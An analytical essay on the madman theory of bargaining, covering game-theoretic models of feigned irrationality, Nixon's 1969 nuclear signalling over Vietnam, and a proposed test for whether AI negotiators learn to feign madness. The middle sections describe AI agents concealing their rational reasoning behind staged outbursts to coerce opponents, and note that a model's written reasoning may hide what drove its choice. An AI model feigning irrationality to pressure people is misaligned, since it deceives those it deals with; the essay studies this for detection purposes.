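# Would AI negotiators and strategic advisers learn to feign irrationality?

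## Why appearing irrational can win a bargain

According to the madman theory, a party in bargaining or war can gain by seeming mad, because its opponents will then believe threats that a sane party would never carry out. Richard Nixon named the theory when he hoped to frighten North Vietnam into a settlement, but the idea is much older. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus traces it back to Machiavelli, who wrote in 1517 that pretending to be mad can at times be wise. American strategists worked out the logic in the late 1950s, when nuclear weapons had made a war between the great powers ruinous for whoever began it.

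The theory was developed with human leaders in mind, but its logic doesn't require a human. AI agents, which choose and take actions on their own, can bargain too. An AI adviser, which recommends actions or assesses an opponent while a human decides, might suggest the tactic to a leader or spot it in someone else. Experiments can test whether AI systems do any of this, but the results are hard to interpret without a clear idea of what the tactic is and why it would ever work.

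### Threats that hurt the threatener

Suppose one country demands a border city from another and threatens nuclear war if the target refuses. The war would destroy both countries, so a sensible government would back down rather than carry out the threat. Because the target can work this out, it refuses to give up the city.

Daniel Ellsberg, one of a circle of strategists at Harvard and the RAND Corporation, analysed this problem in a public lecture in March 1959, later printed as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968). In his analysis, the victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the blackmailer chooses whether to punish or accept. Punishing usually hurts the blackmailer too, which makes the threat implausible from the start.

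A threat is credible when the target believes the threatener will carry it out if the target refuses. A credible threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military force, gives the example of people who walk against the lights on a busy street. Truck drivers stop for them, even though a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver.

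The game of Chicken is a numerical model of the problem. Two drivers, A and B, race toward each other on a narrow road, and each chooses to swerve or drive on. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A drives on | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver does best by driving on while the other swerves, which is worth 5. But if the other driver is certain to drive on, swerving is better, because it is worth 1 and crashing is worth 0. A can announce before the race that it will never swerve. This announcement is cheap talk, because A loses nothing by making it and is not bound by it. B can reply that if B drove straight at A, A would still prefer 1 to 0.

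A needs a way to change B's estimate of what A will do. Let *p* be the probability B assigns to A driving on. Swerving then gives B an average of 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 3 − 2*p*, while driving on gives B 5(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 5 − 5*p*. Swerving is the better choice for B once *p* exceeds two thirds.

One way to raise *p* as far as possible is commitment, which means giving up one's later choices so that one has to keep a threat or promise. If A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where B can see, B can only choose between a payoff of 1 and a payoff of 0, so B swerves. A gets 5 because it has fewer options than before.

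In his university lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) stresses that the sacrifice must be observable and irreversible. A driver who throws out the steering wheel unseen gains nothing and can no longer swerve. In Slantchev's example of a crisis, a side gains 1 by winning and loses 1 by backing down alone, and each side loses 5 if they clash. Without commitment, in the equilibrium he considers the reasonable prediction, each side escalates one time in five and loses 0.2 on average. A side that first burns the bridge behind its own army, so that it cannot retreat, forces the other to back down and gains 1.

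### When reason is a handicap

Commitment removes A's option to swerve. A reputation for madness affects the same belief, *p*, but A can still swerve. If B thinks that A is too enraged or confused to compare payoffs of 1 and 0, B has a reason to swerve.

The worse a crash would be for B, the less likely A has to be to drive on before B should swerve. If the crash is worth 0 to B, the threshold is a two-thirds chance, which is hard for A to reach by acting mad. If the crash is worth −20 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 9 percent, and at −197 it is 1 percent. Nuclear weapons gave new force to the old idea of feigning madness because, when a collision would be terrible enough, a small doubt about the other driver's sanity can be enough to make a player swerve.

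Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that many attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities" in certain conflicts. He treated rationality as a set of separate abilities, including consistent values, sound calculation and the capacity to receive messages. A person can lose or give up one of these and keep the rest, and it may be rational to want the power to give one up. Schelling had heard that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate carelessness about their own injury, which lets them coerce the staff and makes the staff's threats useless.

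In that example, seeming mad has two advantages. It can make one's own threats believable, and it can weaken the threats of others, because a threat doesn't work on someone who doesn't understand it. To illustrate the first, Schelling borrowed a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who walks past the London police with explosives in his jacket and a hand on the detonator. The police leave him alone because they believe he would use it. To illustrate the second, Schelling recalled Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister of the early 1950s. Western diplomats tried to warn Mossadegh what his obstinacy over oil would do to his country, but could not tell whether he understood them.

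Schelling doubted that his own government could make much use of appearing irrational. He argued that a government that has to look responsible can hardly seem impetuous forever, and that actually becoming fanatical would be a great sacrifice to make for convincing threats. He preferred commitment, in which a country arranges matters so that it cannot help reacting as it said it would, or would suffer overwhelming losses if it didn't. Appearing irrational also works only against a sane opponent. Schelling observed that threats often fail to control madmen, just as they fail with small children. If both drivers in Chicken are mad, or both feign madness and neither gives way, the cars collide.

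### Which kind of madness

In another 1959 lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness", Ellsberg asked what sort of madness would help a blackmailer. McManus, who quotes the lecture at length, finds two answers in it. The first is unpredictability, which leads the target to believe that "this blackmailer is at least 1% likely to do anything". The second is abnormal payoffs. Such a blackmailer is consistent and even calculating, but does not mind the losses war would bring or sees no value in anything short of total victory.

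Unpredictability and abnormal payoffs work differently in Chicken. An unpredictable driver has the ordinary payoffs but might drive on anyway in a fit of temper. That raises *p* a little, which is enough to make B swerve only if B dreads the crash. A driver with abnormal payoffs might value a crash at 2 and the humiliation of swerving alone at 1. Driving on is then this driver's best choice whatever B does, so B will swerve if B knows these payoffs. In game theory, this second driver is rational but has very unusual preferences.

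Ellsberg did not mean this as advice. In a letter to *The Harvard Crimson*, he described all six lectures as an abstract analysis of the role of threats in bargaining. Decades later he wrote in his memoirs that he had never thought the strategy advisable under any circumstances, and he told McManus by email that he had meant to warn about how US adversaries might behave. The historian Jeffrey Kimball wrote in History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?* that, as far as he could discern, the circle's members analysed and criticised the idea in the late 1950s and none of them advocated it.

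McManus keeps Ellsberg's distinction and adds another. Opponents may think a leader is mad only on a particular issue or in particular circumstances, or mad in general. Combining the two distinctions gives four types of perceived madness, and she illustrates each with one leader.

| What opponents believe about the leader | Example | Predicted effect on threats and demands |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs consequences, but has extreme preferences on one issue | Adolf Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis, whom opponents at first thought extreme only about uniting Germans | Helpful |
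| Usually weighs consequences, but may stop doing so when provoked | Nikita Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis | Potentially helpful |
| Weighs consequences, but has extreme preferences on everything | Saddam Hussein | Harmful |
| Often fails to weigh consequences, even without provocation | Muammar al-Qaddafi | Harmful |

A threat to attack unless the target complies also contains a promise not to attack if it does. The predictions depend on this promise, which Chicken leaves out because it ends after one round. When a leader's extreme wishes concern a single region, the target can hand over the region and expect to be left in peace. But if the leader wants everything, or attacks without cause, a concession won't bring lasting peace, and the target may prefer to fight now, before its enemy grows stronger. McManus uses the four leaders to show that the argument is plausible, and cautions that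 other factors also shaped what happened to them. If she is right, a negotiator who wants to fake madness should seem extreme about only one issue.

### Feigning and its neighbours

Feigning irrationality means showing less reason or self-control than one has in order to change what the other side does. A madman strategy uses feigned irrationality to support a threat that a sane actor would not carry out. McManus points out that opponents should respond to a successful pretence as they would to real irrationality. Nobody can therefore identify feigning from the opponent's reaction alone. The evidence has to come from the party putting on the display, and several other things can look just like feigning.

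Plain bluffing is the most common of these. A seller who invents a rival buyer is lying about a fact, and a state that threatens a war it has no plan to fight is lying about an intention, but both still present themselves as rational. Someone who feigns madness is lying about how they make decisions. Ellsberg's abnormal payoffs blur this distinction, because ordinary hagglers also exaggerate how much they care. It is sensible to draw the line at preferences no sane actor would hold, such as indifference to one's own ruin, and to count overstating how badly one wants a discount as bluffing.

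Ellsberg listed binding oneself irrevocably and appearing irrational as separate ways to make a threat plausible. Only the second can involve pretence. If a software purchasing agent's code forbids any bid over $500, its statement that it can't go higher is true, however unreasonable it looks to the seller.

An AI agent can also appear irrational by mistake. Schelling included faulty calculation among the forms of irrationality, and AI agents are capable of it. A language model that loses track of its budget and turns down a good offer may look stubborn, and may even profit if the other side panics, but it isn't feigning. An agent that really is stubborn isn't feigning either, because it has no more rational strategy to conceal. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned an agent reward, could produce a negotiator that never lowers a demand because it has learned no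 other way to play.

### A test for AI agents

An AI agent feigns irrationality, in the sense used from here on, if it meets three conditions:

1. Concealment: the agent shows less reason or control than its private reasoning or its other behaviour reveals.
2. Purpose: it does so for the effect on the other side.
3. Origin: the tactic came from training or from the agent's own reasoning, and not from an instruction.

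Showing that an agent is feigning irrationality requires a comparison, such as between a furious message and the calm calculation the agent wrote just before sending it. If no such calculation exists, an experimenter can compare the agent's behavior across situations. An agent probably does not lack skill if it values offers correctly when it plays alone or when outbursts cannot help it, and misjudges them only when it faces an opponent who might give way.

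Purpose is harder to establish, because a display of irrationality can affect an opponent without the agent intending it to. The most direct evidence is a passage in which the agent reasons that looking irrational will make the other side give in. Researchers can also test for purpose indirectly by preventing the opponent from seeing the display, or by replacing the opponent with a script that never changes its moves, and telling the agent they have done so. If the display is meant to influence the opponent, it should then fade. For an agent without language, the training record may show whether the odd behaviour increased because it influenced opponents and so earned reward.

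The first step in tracing why an agent acted irrationally is to check the text it received. A persona prompt tells a language model what character to play, so a model that rages after reading "you are an unstable dictator" has shown that it can follow directions. This matters because anyone can write such a prompt, but it doesn't show that the model would choose the tactic itself. Some instructions fall in between. "Win at any cost" sets a goal but leaves the method open, so a model that responds by acting mad has chosen that method itself. Running the same agent without the persona, or comparing it before and after training, helps to separate these cases.

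Much of the evidence on language models comes from the reasoning they write before they reply, which an experimenter can hide from the opponent. Researchers can collect this reasoning for every move of every game, whereas a historian who wants to know whether a leader was acting has to hope for a diary or an indiscreet aide. But the written reasoning may not be a full record of what led to the move. A model can leave out what decided its choice, or write a justification for a choice that was already fixed. In a simulated crisis, the reasoning may also be part of the role, so that a model playing a ruthless general writes down what a ruthless general would think.

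If a model's notes contain an explicit plan to seem out of control, and it then sends a message that carries out the plan, that is strong evidence of feigning. The lack of such a plan in the notes is only weak evidence against it. In both cases, a better test is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes too. For example, if a model writes that its anger is only for show, the anger should stop when there is no one to influence.

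## A crisis game in which a sane leader pretends to be mad

In Chicken, A gains if B thinks A may be too mad to swerve. But if acting mad makes opponents give way, sane leaders will act mad too, and B should then take any display of madness less seriously. How much of the advantage A keeps depends on how often sane leaders pretend, which depends on how B responds.

Acharya and Grillo (2015), in *War with Crazy Types*, solve this problem for a crisis between two countries, A and B. They begin with a small game in which only A's sanity is in doubt. A either keeps the peace or attacks. If A attacks, B either surrenders or retaliates. If B retaliates, A either accepts an armistice or wages total war.

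| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 2 | 3 |
| Surrender by B | 3 | 1 |
| Armistice | 3 − *w* | *w* |
| Total war | 0 | 0 |

The number *w*, between 1 and 3, measures how well B comes out of a limited war, so it is higher when B is militarily stronger. Fighting is wasteful, since the two sides' payoffs add up to 5 under peace, 4 after a surrender, 3 after an armistice and 0 after total war.

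If B knows that A is sane, there is no war. A sane A would take the armistice after B retaliated, because 3 − *w* is more than 0. B foresees this and would retaliate, because *w* is more than 1. A foresees the retaliation and keeps the peace, because an armistice is worth less to A than the 2 it already has.

Acharya and Grillo then make B unsure whether A is sane. With probability *p*, A is a strategic type, who weighs consequences and picks the best action. Otherwise A is a crazy type, who always attacks and always answers retaliation with total war. Before play starts, B therefore believes A is crazy with probability 1 − *p*, which is called the prior. A knows that B is sane.

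### Why a sane leader attacks only sometimes

Suppose a sane A never attacked. B would then know that any attack came from a crazy A, and would surrender because retaliating would bring total war. A sane A would therefore gain by attacking and passing for crazy, since its payoff would be 3 instead of 2.

Now suppose a sane A always attacked. Both types would behave alike, so after an attack B would still believe that A is sane with probability *p*. Retaliating would give B *w* against a sane A and 0 against a crazy one, or *pw* on average, while surrendering would give it 1. If *p* is greater than 1/*w*, B does better by retaliating every time. A sane A would then end up with an armistice, which is worse for it than keeping the peace.

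As long as the prior is small enough for *p* to exceed 1/*w*, the only stable outcome is one in which a sane A sometimes attacks and B sometimes retaliates. Each would choose at random only if its two options were equally good, and this condition determines both probabilities.

B has to retaliate at a rate that leaves a sane A indifferent between attacking and keeping the peace. If B retaliates with probability *r*, attacking gives A an average payoff of 3(1 − *r*) + (3 − *w*)*r*, which simplifies to 3 − *wr*. Peace gives A 2, so the two are equal when *r* = 1/*w*.

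A's rate has to leave B indifferent. Let *a* be the probability, in B's eyes, that an attacker is sane. Retaliating gives B *aw* on average and surrendering gives 1, so *a* must equal 1/*w*. If a sane A attacks with probability *α*, then sane attacks occur with probability *pα* and crazy attacks with probability 1 − *p*. The sane share of all attacks is *pα*/(*pα* + 1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 1/*w* and solving gives

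*α* = (1 − *p*) / [(*w* − 1)*p*].

### How a one percent doubt leads to war

Acharya and Grillo illustrate the result with a weak B, for which *w* = 1.1, and a 1 percent prior probability that A is crazy. In 1,000 crises, A is crazy in about 10 and sane in 990. The crazy leaders all attack, and the sane ones attack about 10 percent of the time, making about 110 attacks in total. B retaliates against 10 of every 11 attacks, which leads to about 100 wars and 10 surrenders. About 91 of the wars are between two sane leaders and end in an armistice. The other 9 are total wars against a crazy A.

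So the chance of war is 10 percent, ten times the chance that A is crazy. In general, the chance of war is (1 − *p*)/(*w* − 1). The paper's figure is slightly over 10 percent because its formula adds the sane leader's attack rate without multiplying it by the probability that A is sane.

B's payoffs explain the multiplication. A weak B gains only 0.1 by retaliating against a pretender, because an armistice is worth 1.1 and surrender is worth 1. It loses 1 by retaliating against a crazy leader. B is therefore willing to retaliate only if there are at least ten pretenders for every crazy leader, and sane leaders pretend just often enough to reach that ratio. B knows that about 91 percent of attackers are pretending, but it still gives in to one attack in eleven.

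The size of the effect depends heavily on *w*. If B is strong enough that an armistice is worth 2 to it, one pretender per crazy leader is enough for B to retaliate half the time, and a 1 percent prior produces only a 1 percent chance of war. The tenfold figure applies when B has little to gain by fighting back.

### What the pretence earns

When a sane A attacks in this example, B surrenders with probability 1/11, which gives A a payoff of 3, and retaliates with probability 10/11, which gives A 1.9. A's average payoff is exactly 2, the same as from peace. Sane leaders therefore feign madness, and start wars by doing so, but gain nothing from it on average.

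The pretense leaves B worse off, however. An attack leaves B with an average of 1 instead of 3, whether it fights or surrenders. B would average 2.98 across all crises if only crazy leaders attacked, but it averages 2.78 when sane leaders pretend as well.

A sane A would do better if it could promise to pretend slightly less often. B would then find attacks alarming enough to surrender every time, and A would get 3 in almost 10 percent of crises and 2 in the rest, for an average of about 2.1. Acharya and Grillo point out that such a promise would not be credible, because once B surrenders to every attack, A would gain by attacking more often. This is the reverse of the commitment that wins at Chicken, since A would have to commit to being less aggressive.

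Pretending to be mad does help A, but only if B already seriously doubts A's sanity. If B's prior probability that A is mad is above 1 − 1/*w*, which is about 9 percent when *w* is 1.1, B prefers to surrender even if it knows that every sane leader attacks. A sane A then attacks every time and gets a payoff of 3.

An AI agent that learns from reward may therefore have little incentive to feign madness. If its opponent retaliates at the rate the model predicts, the agent would get the same reward for attacking as for keeping the peace, so training would favour neither. It would learn to feign madness only against opponents that give in too often or already think it may be out of control.

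### When both sides may be crazy

In the full model, B may be crazy too, and the two sides can bargain. A chooses peace or attack as before. If A attacks, B offers A a share of what is at stake. If A rejects the offer, B chooses between an armistice and total war. A crazy A always attacks and accepts only an offer better than peace. A crazy B always makes the same greedy offer, which would leave A worse off than an armistice, and wages total war if A refuses. A sane B can therefore also pretend to be crazy by making the greedy offer and hoping A believes the act.

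Acharya and Grillo find that sane leaders have two motives. The reputation motive is to pass for crazy and so get a better settlement. It is self-limiting, because an attack stops being frightening if too many sane leaders attack. In the small game, when the prior probability that A is crazy falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, a sane A has to cut its attack rate from about 10 percent to about 1 percent to keep its attacks equally alarming.

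The defense motive is to stop the other side from pretending too often. A's fear that B might be crazy partly protects B. If B looks saner, it loses some of this protection and may have to compensate by conceding less often. The two motives have opposite effects, so an opponent that seems more reasonable doesn't necessarily behave more gently.

Which motive prevails depends on both priors. The paper gives formulas for the boundaries, and an example shows how they work. Suppose peace is worth 0.5 to A and 0.6 to B, and an armistice is worth 0.45 to A and 0.1 to B. A crazy A insists on 0.55 and a crazy B offers 0.3. The formulas then give these results, with rounded boundaries:

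| Chance that B is crazy | Chance that A is crazy | A sane A attacks | Effect of pretending on A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | Any | Never | None, because A drops the tactic |
| 7% to 20% | Below 42% | Sometimes | Neutral |
| 7% to 20% | Above 42% | Always | Gain |
| Below 7% | Below 22% | Sometimes | Neutral |
| Below 7% | Above 22% | Always | Gain |

When both sides are probably sane, as is usual between governments, pretending to be crazy neither helps nor hurts a sane A, as in the small game. It helps only if B already thinks A is quite likely to be crazy, and even then the gain in this example is small. With a 30 percent chance that A is crazy and a 5 percent chance that B is, a sane A averages about 0.51 instead of 0.5. If B is likely enough to be crazy, a sane A doesn't attack, because it would then have to bargain with an opponent who is probably crazy.

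In earlier economic models of reputation, by contrast, a player who gets the chance to build a reputation gains from it. That player is usually long-lived and faces a series of short-lived opponents. In Acharya and Grillo's model, the opponent has as much at stake as the pretender and can adjust its own toughness until the gain disappears.

Two features of the crazy A make it useful for a sane A to imitate. First, its demand is moderate enough that B would rather meet it than fight to an armistice. If it demanded more than that, B would never concede and a sane A would have no reason to pretend. Second, the model assumes that the crazy A is satisfied once B meets the demand and never returns to ask for more. This matches McManus's prediction that madness helps only leaders whose extreme wishes are limited to a single issue. Acharya and Grillo suggest that later work could study madmen who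 want more after each concession.

### Stubbornness in haggling

Most bargaining ends in a price or a contract rather than a war, and the madness that matters there is a refusal to lower one's demand. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyses two players who have to divide a dollar. Each player is either sane or a stubborn type who always demands the same fixed share and accepts nothing less. The two demands add up to more than a dollar. A sane player can copy the stubborn type for as long as it likes, or concede and take what the other player's demand leaves over. Both players value money less the later it comes, so each loses by waiting.

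Suppose each player demands 0.6, so whoever concedes gets 0.4. The discount rate is 0.1 per week, so a week's delay reduces the value of a deal to each player by almost 10 percent. The prior probability of being stubborn is 10 percent for player 1 and 1 percent for player 2.

The first step is to find how fast sane players give in. A player who could have 0.4 now loses 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a week by holding out. If the other side concedes, the player gets 0.6 instead, a gain of 0.2. Waiting and conceding are therefore equally good when the other side concedes at a rate of 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 a week, or roughly a 2 percent chance in any tenth of a week. If the rate were higher, nobody would concede, and if it were lower, everybody would concede at once. Both players face the same numbers, so each concedes at a rate of 0.2 a week.

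As sane players drop out, a player who is still holding out looks more likely to be stubborn. At a concession rate of 0.2 per week, a 10 percent prior that a player is stubborn grows to certainty in ln(10)/0.2, or about 11.5 weeks. A 1 percent prior takes ln(100)/0.2, or about 23 weeks. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020), a survey of this literature, describes the process as a race to be taken for stubborn, and player 1 is on course to win it.

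But both players have to finish at the same moment. Once player 2 is certain that player 1 is stubborn, a sane player 2 has nothing to wait for and gives in immediately. If a sane player 2 might still be holding out at that point, player 1 would expect a sudden chance of winning and would refuse to concede just before it, which would contradict the steady rate of 0.2.

The slower player, player 2, therefore has to catch up at the very beginning, which it can only do by conceding immediately with some probability *q*. If it doesn't concede, the chance that it is stubborn rises from 0.01 to 0.01/(1 − *q*). This has to equal player 1's 0.1, so *q* is 0.9. If player 2 doesn't concede at the start, both players are then equally likely to be stubborn, and the contest can last up to 11.5 weeks.

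After allowing for the cost of delay, a sane player 1 can expect 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 of the dollar. A sane player 2 can expect 0.40, the same as it would get by conceding at the start. So feigning stubbornness benefits only the player with the stronger reputation.

If both priors are 1 percent, neither player has to catch up and neither concedes at once. Each can expect 0.40, less than the 0.50 from an even split, because both act stubborn and the delay uses up part of the money they are fighting over.

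More extreme demands don't help either. Suppose both priors are still 1 percent but player 2's stubborn type asks for 0.5 instead of 0.6. Player 1 now loses more by holding out, because it is turning down a better offer, and player 2 wins the race. Player 1 concedes immediately about 60 percent of the time, and a sane player 2 can expect 0.46 instead of 0.40. Players who can choose among several stubborn types to copy therefore have a reason to pick a moderate one. Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as the chance of stubbornness shrinks toward zero on both sides at the same pace. If there are also enough different stubborn types to copy, the players divide the money according to patience, with the more patient player getting more.

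The model doesn't allow for ordinary haggling, in which the two sides approach each other in small steps. A player who lowers its demand even slightly shows that it isn't the stubborn type, and when offers come quickly it then does no better than if it had conceded entirely. Real bargainers do make small concessions without giving in completely, and Fanning and Wolitzky list the absence of gradual concessions among the predictions that fail in experiments.

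The central prediction has held up better. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2014) ran the game in a laboratory, where participants faced either another person or a computer that never moved from a fixed demand, without knowing which. These participants made the computer's demand more often than those who knew they were always facing a person. Many still asked for an even split, though, and agreements took longer than the theory predicts. People evidently do feign stubbornness, but less strongly and with less precise timing than in the model.

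### What the target has to know, remember and fear

Both models assume that everyone knows the priors. A knows how likely B thinks it is that A is crazy, B knows that A knows, and so on. Real leaders and bargainers have only a rough idea of such numbers, and mistakes can hurt them badly. In the crisis game with *w* = 1.1, a leader who thinks B puts the chance that the leader is mad above the 9 percent threshold will attack every time and expect B to surrender. If B actually puts that chance at only 1 percent and understands what the leader is doing, B will retaliate every time.

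Wolitzky studied how much a bargainer can secure without relying on such shared knowledge. In his model, players announce demands and have a known chance of becoming bound to them, but they needn't guess correctly what the other side expects. Against a sane opponent, a player with a 1 percent chance of becoming bound can guarantee itself about 18 percent of the money, and a player with a 10 percent chance can guarantee itself about 30 percent. A small chance of stubbornness therefore helps a player even when the two sides' beliefs don't match, but it secures much less than player 1's 0.58.

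Better information about the other side, such as a good profile of its leader, would also change these results, but not always for the better. In one model that Fanning and Wolitzky cite, the two sides agree immediately when they have full information about what each will accept, but partial information can make bargaining less efficient.

The target also has to learn from what it sees. Feigned stubbornness works because each week of holding out makes the other side more convinced that the stubbornness is real. In an example from *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025), a carpet seller asks $10,000, a buyer offers $4,000, and each suspects that the other may be stubborn. The buyer then visibly takes a pill that keeps erasing the memory of how long they have been haggling. However long the seller holds out, the buyer never becomes more convinced that the seller is stubborn, and there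 is an equilibrium in which the seller gives in. People have no such pill, but Schlegel and Sun argue that AI agents could commit to forgetting by running on secure hardware that provably deletes what they have learned. This might protect an AI agent against a madman strategy that would work on a human.

Pretending to be mad also works poorly on a target that has a good alternative to a deal. Compte and Jehiel showed that if each side can get more by walking away than a stubborn opponent would leave it, acting stubborn only drives the other side out. In the haggling example, an outside offer worth 0.45 to each player would be enough to make both drop the act and settle at once on roughly equal shares. Shoppers usually have an alternative because they can go to another seller, but a country facing an attack can often only fight or give in.

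Finally, pretending to be mad works only if some leaders might really be mad. If B were certain that A is sane, the attack rate in the crisis game would be zero, and a display of madness would persuade nobody. Acharya and Grillo assume that crazy types exist and cite research on pride and wishful thinking to suggest why some people bargain as if they were crazy. Evolutionary models offer possible explanations for how tough preferences could survive in a population. Kambe does without crazy types. All his players start out sane, but after making a demand, each has some chance of becoming unable to retreat from it. If that chance is 10 percent for one player and 1 percent for the other, and they are equally patient, they agree immediately and the player more likely to get stuck receives two thirds of the money.

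Stubborn types may be easy to find among AI agents. The purchasing agent with the $500 limit is one, and it needs no pride or delusion to hold its position. If sellers meet enough agents like it, a more flexible agent can also refuse to go above $500, and sellers will have no quick way to tell the two apart.

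## Nixon's nuclear signals over Vietnam in 1969

In 1969, Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, tried to frighten North Vietnam and its Soviet ally by making Nixon seem mad. The attempt ended with nuclear-armed bombers circling over Alaska, and it won no concessions. Historians have an unusually good record of Nixon's private thinking at the time, because his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, kept a diary and later wrote a memoir, and the US government has released many of the secret plans.

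### What Haldeman remembered

Haldeman gave the madman theory one paragraph in his 1978 memoir, *The Ends of Power*. He recalled Nixon saying that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he "might do anything to stop the war". As History News Network's *The "Madman Theory" Was Quintessential Nixon* retells it, Nixon meant to look obsessed, angry and impossible to restrain. He expected the act to work because he had built his career on fierce anticommunism. He would seem extreme about one issue and liable to lose control when provoked, which are the two kinds of madness that McManus thinks can help.

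Haldeman was an imperfect witness. He was in prison for perjury in the Watergate cover-up when the book came out, and he was recalling a conversation that took place on a beach in the summer of 1968, according to the New Books Network's summary of historian Zachary Jacobson's *On Nixon's Madness*. Time's *New Watergate tales from Nixon's top aide provoke heated denials* called his story "badly flawed". In *Ehrlichman Reviews Haldeman*, Nixon's former domestic adviser John Ehrlichman noted that Haldeman began his final corrections only after the printers had set the type, and suggested that haste might explain the factual errors.

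Few scholars took the paragraph seriously at first, but most now accept its substance because papers released later describe the same strategy. In a March 1969 memorandum, Kissinger advised Nixon that "we must worry the Soviets" that the United States might "get out of control". Burr and Kimball (2015) think Kissinger's aide Morton Halperin probably drafted it. In 1972 Kissinger told a Pentagon official that the president's strategy was to push so many chips into the pot that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'". These papers can't confirm the exact words of a private conversation, but they show why the White House meant to look less controlled than it was.

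As Dwight Eisenhower's vice president, Nixon came to believe that nuclear threats could help end a war. Eisenhower believed that a nuclear warning to China, passed through India in 1953, had helped to end the Korean War. When State Department officials checked the story in 1965, they found only vague signals that someone might have read as a nuclear warning. The National Security Archive (2023), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, judges that the warnings probably mattered little to Mao. Nixon may therefore have copied a tactic that had not worked in Korea.

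### Threats with a deadline

The campaign began within days of Nixon's inauguration. At a Pentagon lunch on 27 January 1969, he and his advisers discussed military moves that might "jar" the North Vietnamese at the peace talks in Paris. The military planners' first list included a feigned "technical escalation", in which experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would make a visible trip to the Far East. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, passed the list on with a note saying he was more impressed by its disadvantages than its promise. Kissinger asked for something less conspicuous.

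On 17 March Nixon began secretly bombing communist bases in Cambodia. Kissinger's assistant Alexander Haig had listed such bombing two weeks earlier as a way to signal an intent to escalate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*. In the spring the navy practised laying mines in the Philippines to make Hanoi think the US was about to close the port of Haiphong. Hanoi made no concessions.

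In July, Nixon asked Jean Sainteny, a French intermediary, to tell Hanoi that without a solution by 1 November he would turn to "measures of great consequence and force". In August he told the president of Romania, who had his own channels to Hanoi, that he didn't make idle threats. On 27 September, while Kissinger was meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, Nixon telephoned as planned so that Kissinger could pass on a message. According to *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002), the message was that the train had left the station and was heading down the tracks.

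The deadline had a real plan behind it, called Duck Hook. Navy officers drafted it in July as a 50-page scheme to mine Haiphong harbor. In September Kissinger told a small group of aides to examine a "savage, decisive blow", and the plan grew to include heavy bombing. A planning paper from mid-September included two nuclear options: blocking three passes between North Vietnam and Laos with "clean" weapons, presumably ones that would cause little fallout, and cutting two railway lines to China. The National Security Archive (2006) cautions that the documents it published on Duck Hook don't settle whether Nixon or Kissinger specifically asked for nuclear plans. But two of Kissinger's aides, Anthony Lake and Roger Morris, wrote on 29 September that the president had to decide beforehand how far he would go, because he could not confront the question of tactical nuclear weapons halfway through.

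Nixon pretended to have less control than he had over whether to carry out his threat. He was still considering carrying it out, so he was not simply bluffing.

### Why Nixon dropped Duck Hook

Nixon cancelled the operation between 2 and 6 October, and historians disagree about how much credit the antiwar movement deserves. Organisers had called national demonstrations for 15 October and 13–15 November, before and after the deadline. In announcing a 2023 documentary on the subject, the National Security Archive said the movement had "forced" Nixon to abandon escalation. Burr and Kimball had put it more mildly in 2015, writing that the protests "shaped" his decision to postpone it.

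The milder version fits the documents better. In a telephone call on 29 September, Nixon worried that an attack in early November could produce "horrible results" among the demonstrators. But his first idea was to attack sooner, before 15 October. Kissinger objected that this would confuse the North Vietnamese and look like a trick, since they had been given until November.

Nixon also had reasons not to attack that had little to do with the marches. Laird and the secretary of state, William Rogers, opposed escalation. Laird warned that under a parallel plan by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, the US could lose more than 100 aircraft in five days without decisive results. Nixon doubted that public support would last the three to six months the campaign might take. He could see that his threats since July had not moved Hanoi, and a lull in the fighting gave him some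 hope that South Vietnam's army could take over the war. The protests made several of these problems worse, but nothing in the record shows that Nixon would have attacked without them.

### The secret alert

When Nixon dropped Duck Hook, he was left with an ultimatum he was not going to carry out, and he feared the communists would take this for weakness. He substituted a worldwide military alert, officially the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test, which ran from 13 to 30 October.

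In their order *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, for actions that would be "discernible to the Soviets" but not threatening. The command stopped its training flights on 13 October and put more bombers on ground alert. It resumed flying on 18 October and stopped again on 25 October. Elsewhere, forces kept radio silence, missile submarines put to sea, and warships made unusual movements from the Atlantic to the Sea of Japan. The chiefs left the formal alert level, DEFCON, unchanged.

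The last step was Giant Lance, in which nuclear-armed B-52s flew a circuit over eastern Alaska from 27 October. Six took off on each of three days, and each flight lasted about 18 hours. The air force had not flown nuclear-armed bombers on airborne alert since one crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. The chiefs ended the whole operation on 30 October.

Almost nobody besides Nixon, Kissinger, Haig and Haldeman knew the purpose of the alert. The commanders who carried it out did not, though some air force officers guessed that it concerned Vietnam. On 6 November General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained to Laird that he could hardly measure the test's success when "the objectives of the test are unknown". The public learned of the alert only in 1983, from a book by the journalist Seymour Hersh.

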